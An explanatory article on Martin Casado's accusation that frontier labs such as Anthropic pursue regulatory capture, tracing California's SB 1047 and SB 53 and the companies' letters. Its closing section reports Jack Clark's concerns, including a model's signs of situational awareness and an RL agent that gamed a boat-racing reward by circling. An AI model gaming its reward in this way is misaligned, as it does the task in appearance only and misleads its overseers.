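# Martin Casado's accusation that frontier AI labs, including Anthropic, seek regulatory capture

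## What does Casado accuse the large AI labs of?

Martin Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and a persistent critic of AI safety legislation in the United States. Since 2023 he has argued that licensing and liability rules for advanced AI would protect the companies that already lead the field and hurt startups, university researchers and the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulated industry, or some firms in it, bends the rules to serve itself instead of the public. Critics aim the charge at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and above all at Anthropic, which has publicly supported some of the rules in question. Casado's own claims are narrower than the harshest versions of the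 charge, which come from other people.

Casado came to AI policy from computer networking. In a public conversation with Senator Todd Young, which a16z published, he recalled working on supercomputers as a student in Flagstaff, Arizona, and then in the weapons program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He later co-founded Nicira, a networking company that VMware bought for $1.26 billion. He leads a16z's infrastructure fund, which 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025) puts at $1.25 billion. He told Young that he did not share the libertarian bent of many investors. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an August 2024 podcast episode about California's AI safety bill, he told Sriram Krishnan that he was a moderate Democrat who had last spoken up on politics some 25 years earlier.

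Casado's firm, a16z, has a large financial stake in the outcome. His team was involved with Cursor, an AI coding tool, and OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Dotan (2026) reports in *A16z's Martin Casado* that the two companies were acquired four days apart. Businesses like these do best when capable models are cheap and plentiful. a16z has also invested in model developers. Mistral, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each named the firm as an investor when they announced funding rounds in 2023 and 2024. a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years, as Masnick (2026) points out, and Meta's open-weight models are among those Casado wants to protect. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile survey of the firm's portfolio, adds that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a committee that can spend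 without limit on elections) and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry can acquire regulation for its own benefit, because government can keep new firms out, hold prices up or hamper substitutes. A few firms share the gain, so each has good reason to lobby for it. The harm is spread across many customers and would-be competitors, who seldom lose enough individually to organize against it. Occupational licensing is a standard example, since people already in the trade can usually meet the requirement and newcomers have to pay to meet it.

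Stigler's model works without anyone sincerely believing in a regulation. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added sincere believers in 1983 with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they had no legal competition that day. The bootleggers profited from laws that the Baptists defended in public. A rule can therefore have honest supporters and still enrich people who don't care about its purpose.

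Regulatory capture can also produce weaker rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad rule that no company influenced is not capture, and neither is lobbying that leads to a good rule.

In early 2024 Wei and his co-authors held 17 interviews with policy experts in government, universities and civil society about how AI companies exert influence. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials' attention toward some harms and away from others, or offer their own safety policies as a template for law. In 13, they described advocacy, meaning lobbying and private meetings. They also described industry funding of academic research (10 interviews), control over what outsiders learn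 about AI systems (9), officials' deference to technical and social status (7) and influence through the media (7).

Most of these experts feared that companies would use such channels to get weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The sample is small and the interviews predate the main legislative fights, so they are poor evidence of what any lab wants in 2026. But they show that the capture Casado warns about is one of several kinds, and that a firm lobbying against regulation can be guilty of another. Wei and colleagues list a16z among the companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

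### From alarm to licensing

The *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) is Casado's fullest early version of the argument. He submitted it to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on "doomsday scenarios", held on December 6, which was one of the closed roundtables that Senator Chuck Schumer convened.

Casado's statement opens by complaining of a "loud chorus" predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". He argues that such predictions distort public opinion and draw attention away from present problems such as cybersecurity and consumer data. They also prompt calls for industry restraint and AI licensing, which he writes will lead to "regulatory frameworks that incumbent behemoths will exploit", at the expense of startups. He argues that academics would suffer too, because few universities can afford to train a large model and most depend on models that others release. In his view,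 the public would also lose the scrutiny that open source software gets from thousands of outside readers, and the United States would lose ground to China.

The statement's weak point is its claim that incumbents would exploit licensing, because it does not explain how. Casado gave an explanation in the 2024 podcast, using the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as his precedent. He called it probably the best thing that could have happened to the social networking monopolies, because they could handle the work of complying and startups could not. This is a recognizable economic mechanism, and it can operate even if no large company lobbied for the law.

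Whether a rule that burdens small firms is still worth having depends on how much harm it prevents. Casado would judge this by marginal risk, meaning the risk a new technology adds beyond that of technologies already in use. In a December 2024 Fortune commentary, *a16z partner Martin Casado*, he argues that existing law already governs computer systems, and that lawmakers should depart from it only once they understand what AI makes possible that earlier systems did not. He wrote that the internet had met this test because worms were a new kind of attack and because a country that relied more heavily on networks became more vulnerable than its adversaries, which upset older assumptions about deterrence. He did not think AI had met it. OpenAI had once held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security, and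 the deepfakes that people expected to skew the 2024 presidential election had not done so in any meaningful case he knew of.

Casado was open to some rules. On the podcast he proposed funding research into marginal risk and, if that came too slowly, regulating particular uses such as deepfakes, child abuse imagery and the disclosure of personal data. He objected to regulating models by size because he thought a small model trained on sensitive data could be far more dangerous than a large general one. In August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed marginal risk again in *The State of American AI Policy*, along with the case for open source as a business strategy. Anjney Midha was then a partner at a16z and has since founded the computing company AMP (Murawczyk, 2026, *The Spinodal Moment*).

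Few people would object to asking what AI adds to existing dangers, but they disagree about what to do before the answer is known. Casado puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. Krishnan, who agreed with him about the California bill, still put the opposing case to him, that some precaution is reasonable if there is even a one or two percent chance of building something smarter than its makers. Asking what AI adds cannot settle that disagreement, because the two sides differ over how much a small chance of catastrophe should count. The answer could also change, since Casado's examples end in 2024 and, by his own standard, later evidence of new dangers would count in favor of regulation.

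The question of marginal risk also bears on the accusation of capture, though Casado does not present it that way. Under Wei's definition, anyone alleging capture has to show that the rule harms the public. That is easy if AI adds no new risk, because a costly safety rule would then have no benefit. But if AI adds a serious new risk, the same rule might favor large firms and still be good policy.

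### Effect, motive and sincerity

Accusing a lab of regulatory capture can mean that the rules it supports would favor it over smaller rivals, that it supports them for that reason, or that its staff do not believe in the dangers they describe. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false. For example, a lab might sincerely fear catastrophe and propose a rule in good faith, and still gain an advantage from it.

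Casado plainly makes the claim about effect. He made it about large technology corporations in general in the 2023 statement, without naming a company, and about Anthropic in the 2024 podcast. Anthropic had written a letter giving very guarded support to the California bill SB 1047, and Casado picked out the idea that developers should owe their best efforts on safety. He reasoned that because Anthropic is known for spending heavily on safety, courts would look to its practice when deciding what best efforts meant, and firms with fewer resources would face liability for falling short. One could argue, he said, that the proposal was "good for Anthropic, but bad for the rest of us". A former congressional staffer described much the same tactic to Wei, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that it need not spend more and its competitors have to catch up.

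Casado stops short of accusing the labs of a motive. His prediction that incumbents "will exploit" a rule concerns what they will do once it exists, and his remark about Anthropic concerns who would benefit. The founders of his firm go further. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, a manifesto for startups, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) write that dominant companies inject themselves into politics and "seek *regulatory capture*", by which they mean laws that shut out new firms. That is a claim about intent, but it covers incumbents in every industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge against Anthropic specifically in October 2025. He wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was still making the charge the following summer,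 according to Fortune (2026). No traceable statement by Casado goes as far about Anthropic's motives.

Casado comes close to saying that the fear of AI is sincere. Asked on the podcast who was behind SB 1047, he used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The Baptists were the wealthy donors and the safety organizations worried about human extinction, and he said of them, "I think they really believe." The bootlegger he named was Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill. He did not put a lab in that role, and he pointed out that OpenAI had come out against the bill, which is hard to reconcile with a charge against the frontier labs as a group. He did find it strange that people who warn most eloquently about AI go to work for the companies building it, or invest in them, but he was criticizing their inconsistency rather than calling their fear a pretense.

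### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

An example with invented figures illustrates the claim about effect. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer, whatever its size, $2 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. Then suppose the legislature exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Invented company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
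|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Startup | $10 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the startup's burden relative to revenue is 2,000 times the lab's, and Casado's point is hard to dispute. With the exemption, only the lab pays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based much of his reply on this difference in an August 2026 post on X. He said that equating regulation with capture was "an overly simplified picture" and that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He cited California's SB 53, a 2025 law with a $500 million revenue threshold. Amodei has as much at stake as Casado, but anyone can check whether a law contains an exemption.

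Part of the argument still holds, because a successful startup will eventually outgrow the exemption. Relative to revenue, the mid-sized developer in the table bears 33 times the lab's burden, though at a third of one percent this is hardly a barrier. The burden could be much larger if the cost is not fixed. If courts measured every covered developer against a lab that spends $200 million a year on safety, matching that would cost the lab 1% of its revenue and the mid-sized developer 33%. This is Casado's worry about best efforts, and the exemption helps only firms that stay below its threshold.

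The effect on startups also depends on what the threshold measures. SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. Casado described a startup that has raised $130 million and spends 80% of it on chips. If all of that computing goes into one model, training costs $104 million and the law applies, even if the company has hardly any revenue. With $10 million in revenue, like the startup in the table, it would again face the 20% burden. Casado acknowledged that he was biased in thinking $100 million is not much money for a startup, since he works with companies planning training runs of that size. Still, his example shows that a revenue threshold protects some companies that a training-cost threshold may not.

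Firms that train no large model and build on other people's have little to fear from higher prices. If the lab passed its entire $2 million on to customers, a startup paying it $3 million a year would owe about $300 more. The serious risk is that a developer stops releasing models the startup relies on. If the startup runs a free open-weight model on rented chips for $1 million a year, the large company behind the model might stop publishing new versions for fear of liability. If the nearest paid substitute costs $2.5 million, a law that does not apply to the startup would cost it 15% of its revenue. Casado's argument about open source rests on this case, and its strength depends on how a particular law treats open-weight releases and whether developers would actually stop making them.

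### Casado's bias and the "black box"

Casado admits that he has a stake in the debate. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said at a conference in December 2024, as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. He thought he should have a voice in the debate but not drive it, admitted that he had been driving it over SB 1047, and hoped academics and technologists would take over. The admission does him credit, but his bias matters more for some of his claims than for others. Readers can divide $2 million by a company's revenue without trusting him. His report that every founder he had spoken to opposed the bill deserves more caution, because those founders move in his circles and many of them want his money. The labs' statements about their own motives deserve the same caution.

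Casado made a factual error in the Senate statement that is harder to excuse. Supporters of safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes", systems whose reasoning nobody can fully explain. Casado told the Senate that recent advances had "now solved this problem", but it remains unsolved three years later.

The error weakens Casado's argument in the statement that openness makes heavy regulation unnecessary because thousands of outsiders can read open source code and find its flaws. It doesn't affect the point about the burden of compliance. A programmer can read source code and work out what it will do, but a model's published weights are billions of numbers. Outsiders who download them can test and modify the model, but they cannot yet predict its behavior by reading the weights.

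## Does the fight over SB 1047 in 2024 fit the accusation?

Casado spent much of 2024 fighting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The bill is a good test of his argument because its drafts and the companies' letters are public, so anyone can check who asked for what. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February. The Assembly approved it on August 28 (Ghaffary, 2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

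### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) concerned "critical harms". These were mainly chemical, biological or nuclear weapons causing mass casualties, and cyberattacks or autonomous AI conduct causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) counted as a "developer" only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

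Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining its tests for dangerous abilities and its safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the threshold.

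Much of the public argument was about an earlier and harsher draft. The July text would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would issue standards, charge fees and adjust the thresholds. It also required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, let the state seek fines even if nobody had been harmed, and set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

Wiener announced amendments on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the new agency from the bill and gave some of its powers to an existing one. He also dropped the perjury clause, limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard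 in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as the July text had required.

### a16z's objections

In June, Casado's colleague Anjney Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He reasoned that nobody had settled what counts as a training cost, so large companies with lawyers and lobbyists would shape the definition while small teams struggled to comply. He did not name a company that had sought the bill. The July text partly settled the definition by counting only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data. It did not specify how to count failed or repeated training runs, a gap that Casado also pointed out.

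On August 2 a16z (2024) sent Wiener a letter about the July text, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm wrote that the $100 million threshold offered startups little protection, because several that it had funded had raised more than that to train models. It also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but under the July text the duties applied only to someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. To show that coverage would spread, a16z counted three existing models above that fine-tuning threshold, but their makers had trained them from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10²⁶. Its complaint about fine-tuning was stronger, because without a minimum cost the rule could have reached small companies as computing became cheaper. The minimum cost added in August fixed this.

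The letter's points about liability were also partly right. Executives would have had to estimate, under penalty of perjury, how much harm a model might do, and a16z expected lawyers to tell startups to list every conceivable risk. The firm also warned that auditors had no agreed safety standards to apply and that competitors could get confidential reports through public records requests. The final text removed the perjury clause and exempted the reports from such requests, but kept the audits.

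a16z noted that the July draft's definition of shutdown included any covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it. Developers can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so anyone who released a model's weights would have been unable to comply. But the draft was inconsistent, because it also classed an unmodified copy as a "derivative", and derivatives counted only if the developer controlled them. The final text covered only models the developer controlled.

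a16z's claim that the bill favored closed models rested mostly on an advisory committee that could issue guidelines for open-source developers. This was thin. Those guidelines were for models that could not cause critical harm, and the final text had no such committee. The letter also called the bill vague, unconstitutional and bad for California's economy, and argued that existing law already punished people who built bioweapons or attacked computer networks.

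The amendments did not remove Casado's main objection, which was that the bill made developers liable. In December 2024 he called SB 1047 the worst of that year's AI bills for this reason, as Brice reported. He said liability might be "something worth doing with AI, maybe", but that it broke with "30 to 40 years of policy". Midha had compared such liability to blaming a carmaker for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. In response to this kind of comparison, Anthropic agreed that a laptop maker should not be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it, but argued that developers can train an AI model to refuse.

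That answer works better for closed models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals, so a developer that releases the weights would find it harder to meet a duty based on safeguards. The bill's final text still required developers to assess the risks of such modifications. It helped open developers by limiting their responsibility to harms that their model had caused or "materially enabled", but a closed lab like Anthropic would still have found the duty easier to meet. This is a better argument for Casado's view than the one in his firm's letter.

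### Anthropic's two letters

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support only if legislators made all its proposed changes. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols, with the state punishing those that published none or lied about them. If a catastrophe then happened, a company with a poor protocol could be liable. The main requests would have had different effects on Anthropic and on smaller firms:

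| Request | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on smaller firms | In the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Fewer lawsuits and fines | Same relief if covered | Partly: fines require harm or imminent risk, but injunctions remain |
| Count the quality of a protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Advantage if its protocol beats its rivals', liability if it is poor | Covered firms risk comparison with richer labs | Yes |
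| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No new regulator | Less risk that a regulator extends the rules to them | Partly: an existing agency takes some powers |
| Allow the state to raise the coverage threshold | Probably still covered | More firms escape over time | Partly: the agency can move the computing threshold either way |
| Exempt fine-tuning below $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is higher | Little direct effect | Frees firms that adapt other companies' models | Partly: $10 million only |
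| Drop the rule on uniform public prices for models and cloud computing | Freer to make special deals | Lose a possible protection against worse prices | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Less paperwork when renting computing power | Same for the few that rent enough to train a covered model | No |
| Narrow whistleblower protections | Fewer disclosures to the state | Less work for contractors | Mostly no |
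| Allow 15 days to report incidents, up from 72 hours | More time | More time if covered | No |
| Remove the perjury clause | Less criminal risk for executives | Same relief if covered | Yes |

Most of these changes would have helped every covered developer, including Anthropic's largest rivals. Their limited effects on firms below the threshold were mostly helpful. The request on fine-tuning is especially hard to reconcile with a plan to burden competitors. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, Anthropic's formula would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on fine-tuning, ten times the limit in the final bill. Anthropic and a16z also shared several complaints, notably about perjury, the new agency's discretion and the rules on fine-tuning.

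Two of Anthropic's requests fit Casado's suspicion better. One concerned the pricing rule, which would have made labs and cloud companies publish uniform prices and might have helped startups that could not negotiate discounts. Anthropic had more to gain from special deals, since two of its investors, Amazon and Google, also sell cloud computing. It argued that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. Calvin said that both startups and larger companies had complained about the rule.

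The other is Anthropic's request about reasonable care. Casado had warned that courts would measure everyone against Anthropic's spending on safety. Neither of the company's letters uses his phrase "best effort", but the July letter proposed liability for protocols that fell short of "best practices". The final bill required courts to consider whether a protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. So the bill did include the kind of comparison Casado had warned about, but only as one of several factors, none of them conclusive. The idea also did not originate with Anthropic, since a draft from before its letter had proposed the same comparison for jury instructions. Still, a mid-sized company that trained a covered model would have had few developers to be compared with except the biggest labs.

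In a letter to Newsom on August 21, after the amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). The company described the amended bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It still worried about injunctions before any harm had occurred and about how the state would direct auditors. It thought the burden was feasible for "companies like ours" and said the bill largely exempted smaller players.

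One sentence in the August letter comes close to what Casado suspected. Anthropic described itself as a company that invests heavily in safety and said it wanted to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry". We can't tell from the letter whether Anthropic wanted to raise its rivals' costs or sincerely feared a careless competitor, because a company with either motive could have written that sentence.

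On Sriram's podcast, Casado called Anthropic's August letter noncommittal and said it "probably cancels itself out". That episode is his only traceable statement from June to September 2024 that names Anthropic. His description is fair, and such a letter makes it unlikely that Anthropic orchestrated SB 1047. A year later the company was still criticizing the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

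### Which companies wanted the bill?

Most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta came out against it, while Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side. The blog argued that the three companies' opposition had proved the capture charge "exactly wrong". On the podcast, Krishnan said OpenAI had objected that the bill would hurt innovation and national security, and that the federal government should handle the matter.

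This is strong evidence that the frontier labs as a group did not want SB 1047, but much weaker evidence that the bill would not have favored them. Companies can oppose a rule that ends up helping them against their rivals. Suppose a law costs a lab $5 million a year and brings it $3 million in business from competitors that the law holds back. The lab loses $2 million overall, so it opposes the law, even though the law helps it against those competitors. Casado's example of the GDPR fits this pattern, since, as Krishnan pointed out, lawmakers had meant it to restrain the big social media companies.

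Anyone who makes this reply can no longer use the opponents' behavior as evidence of a scheme. The case then depends on how the bill would have affected competition, and the $100 million threshold limits that effect. The bill could have hurt companies training models at that scale, or companies that relied on large open-weight models if developers stopped releasing them.

Meta's opposition is consistent with the worry about open-weight models, since it was a giant company that also released its models' weights. Casado said the bill would already have deterred Meta, because its training runs cost more than $100 million. He left out the bill's second condition, that training use more than 10²⁶ operations. Meta had reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1, its largest model that summer, which is well below that threshold, though a later model could easily have exceeded it. a16z also had a real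 precedent, since Meta had just announced that it would withhold a new Llama model from the European Union because of regulation there. That was a different body of law, but the decision shows that legal uncertainty can stop a release.

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill?

Some advocates of regulation made the opposite accusation, that Anthropic had weakened the bill. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, listed SB 1047 among bills that legislators had "defanged", though it thought the basic framework was intact. It said that the changes Anthropic had recommended included looser liability. The July text would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The amendments removed that power at Anthropic's suggestion, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. Some people who worried about AI safety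 also disliked that Anthropic's July letter called catastrophes "still hypothetical".

They had a point, because the threat of a lawsuit afterward deters a company less if the damage could exceed everything it owns, and no lawsuit can undo mass casualties. Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its safety policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product, so Anthropic feared that the state would enforce the wrong practices. It did not want to rely on disclosure alone, and in August it suggested liability, insurance rules or private regulators as stronger incentives. Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable".

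Both accusations assume that Anthropic shaped the bill for its own benefit, and both infer its motive from what it stood to gain. Both could be right about the effect, because a law that requires what a company already does burdens that company less than competitors that do less. Senator Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". But the competitors that had to catch up would mostly have been large. A small company could also write a protocol, since Magic, an AI startup, already had one, according to Anthropic's July letter.

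The order of events doesn't fit well with either the accusation that Anthropic wanted to burden rivals or the accusation that it wanted to avoid regulation. Anthropic first asked for a lighter bill than Wiener's, which would have burdened rivals less. It then gave cautious support to a heavier bill than it had asked for, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

### The veto

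Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held this view, but Casado had made half of the argument a month earlier, when he objected to regulating models by size. However, Newsom's reasoning could also justify covering small models, which would burden the firms a16z wanted to protect.

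The bill's opponents also had influence. Astral Codex Ten blamed the veto partly on investors close to Newsom. It also quoted a complaint about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had written against the bill and whose startup a16z had backed. Newsom named her as an adviser on AI governance on the day of the veto. This doesn't prove that a16z's money changed the outcome, and the blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. But critics use the same kind of evidence, about financial interests and access to officials, against Anthropic.

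Casado said on the podcast that nobody at a16z had told him to campaign and that he saw it as a personal cause. In December, he wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) that the veto had come as a relief to "advocates for common-sense AI regulation". That month he also appeared at a conference with Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who wanted new laws to be guided by a better understanding of AI's risks. There he said that investors should not lead the debate and admitted that, over SB 1047, "I was actually driving the conversation."

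## What happened when Anthropic backed SB 53 and David Sacks attacked Jack Clark?

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a working group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047 and whose startup a16z had backed. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since accepted a senior job at Anthropic. The group reported in June 2025, and Senator Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on some of its recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. In October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

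### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to them and protects model weights from theft. It must follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

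| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | The developer's own published framework |
| Release of a model posing unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
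| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation, large developers only |

The new law resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, except that it leaves out liability for catastrophes. The maximum fine for one violation is small, about 0.014% of revenue at the $7 billion a year Anthropic was earning by October 2025.

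SB 53 also avoids most of Casado's objections to SB 1047. His main complaint was liability, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by a model. He gave the example of a startup that spends $104 million on a training run. Under SB 53, if that startup has low revenue, it has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can't fine it under SB 53, though an employee could still sue it for retaliation. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require open-weight developers to safeguard against what other people do to their models, although those with large revenues must publish risk assessments.

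SB 53 applies a version of Casado's test of marginal risk. The working group had told policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", and the law accordingly excludes dangerous information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), argued that the remaining dangers were new because designing a pathogen or launching a large cyberattack used to take an expert. Casado could still dispute the evidence for this.

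Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, then complained that the bill regulated small developers too lightly. They wanted the rules to depend on a model's risk and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with a small team. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The objection is fair on safety grounds, but meeting it would have put more of the burden on startups. Anthropic, unlike these critics, praised the exemption for small developers.

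The exemption has two weaknesses. First, the legislature can remove it. The law states that models from smaller companies may one day need regulation, and from 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to change the thresholds. Second, large customers and investors may expect startups to follow the rules anyway. The law firm Mintz (2025) told founders that SB 53 probably did not apply to them, but predicted that its standards would appear in procurement checklists and investors' checks, and that startups without basic AI governance could lose business. Mintz did not estimate the cost.

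### Why Anthropic endorsed the bill

Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted. It approved of SB 53's reliance on disclosure and argued that, without a law, labs might cut back their safety work and publish less to compete. It also said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier labs, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed.

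Critics can read that last point as an admission. Suppose Anthropic already spends $5 million a year on safety frameworks and reports, while a rival spends $1 million. If a new law effectively requires $5 million, Anthropic pays nothing extra and the rival pays $4 million more. Anthropic would see this as a reason for the law, because without it the rival saves $4 million by being less careful and Anthropic comes under pressure to do the same. Both sides can agree that the law costs more for companies that are less careful, and still disagree about whether that is a flaw in the law.

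SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so an extra $4 million would be less than 1% of such a company's revenue. That would annoy a large competitor but would hardly keep a new one out. Each company also writes its own framework, so Anthropic's spending does not automatically become the legal standard, which had been Casado's fear about "best efforts". A little of that problem remains because frameworks must explain how a developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest labs will do much to shape that consensus.

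From Casado's point of view, the changes Anthropic wanted next are more suspicious. The company called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable start but worried that it would miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. A year earlier, it had asked California to drop a proposed agency with similar powers. Stricter rules could eventually reach companies that SB 53 spares, although Anthropic said in the same statement that startups should not bear unnecessary burdens.

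Casado has no traceable statement about SB 53 or the dispute that followed in October, though he may have commented on X. The closest is his August 2025 podcast with Midha, which came out before Anthropic endorsed the bill. His colleagues at a16z criticized such laws. In April, the firm called the burden of AI disclosure mandates "extraordinarily expensive" for startups and argued that the mandates could be unconstitutional (Axios, 2025). It was responding to a range of bills, including some that would make companies disclose their training data. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for a16z, argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should regulate only harmful uses within their borders.

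After SB 53 passed, Collin McCune, who runs a16z's government affairs, warned that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", according to Project Liberty (2025). Casado had made the same argument about SB 1047, a much stricter bill. SB 53 seems unlikely to squeeze out a startup that has to provide little more than a short description of its model, unless other states add heavier rules or customers impose their own.

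### Clark's essay and Sacks's post

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy at the time, gave a speech that autumn at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on October 13. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought AI had turned out to be "a real and mysterious creature". He described himself as both optimistic about the technology and "deeply afraid".

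Clark gave several reasons for his fear. Anthropic's latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. AI tools had also begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors. And he recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an AI agent learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent drove its boat in circles and repeatedly set it on fire instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points. Clark believed modern language models had the same basic problem, since their training also rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want.

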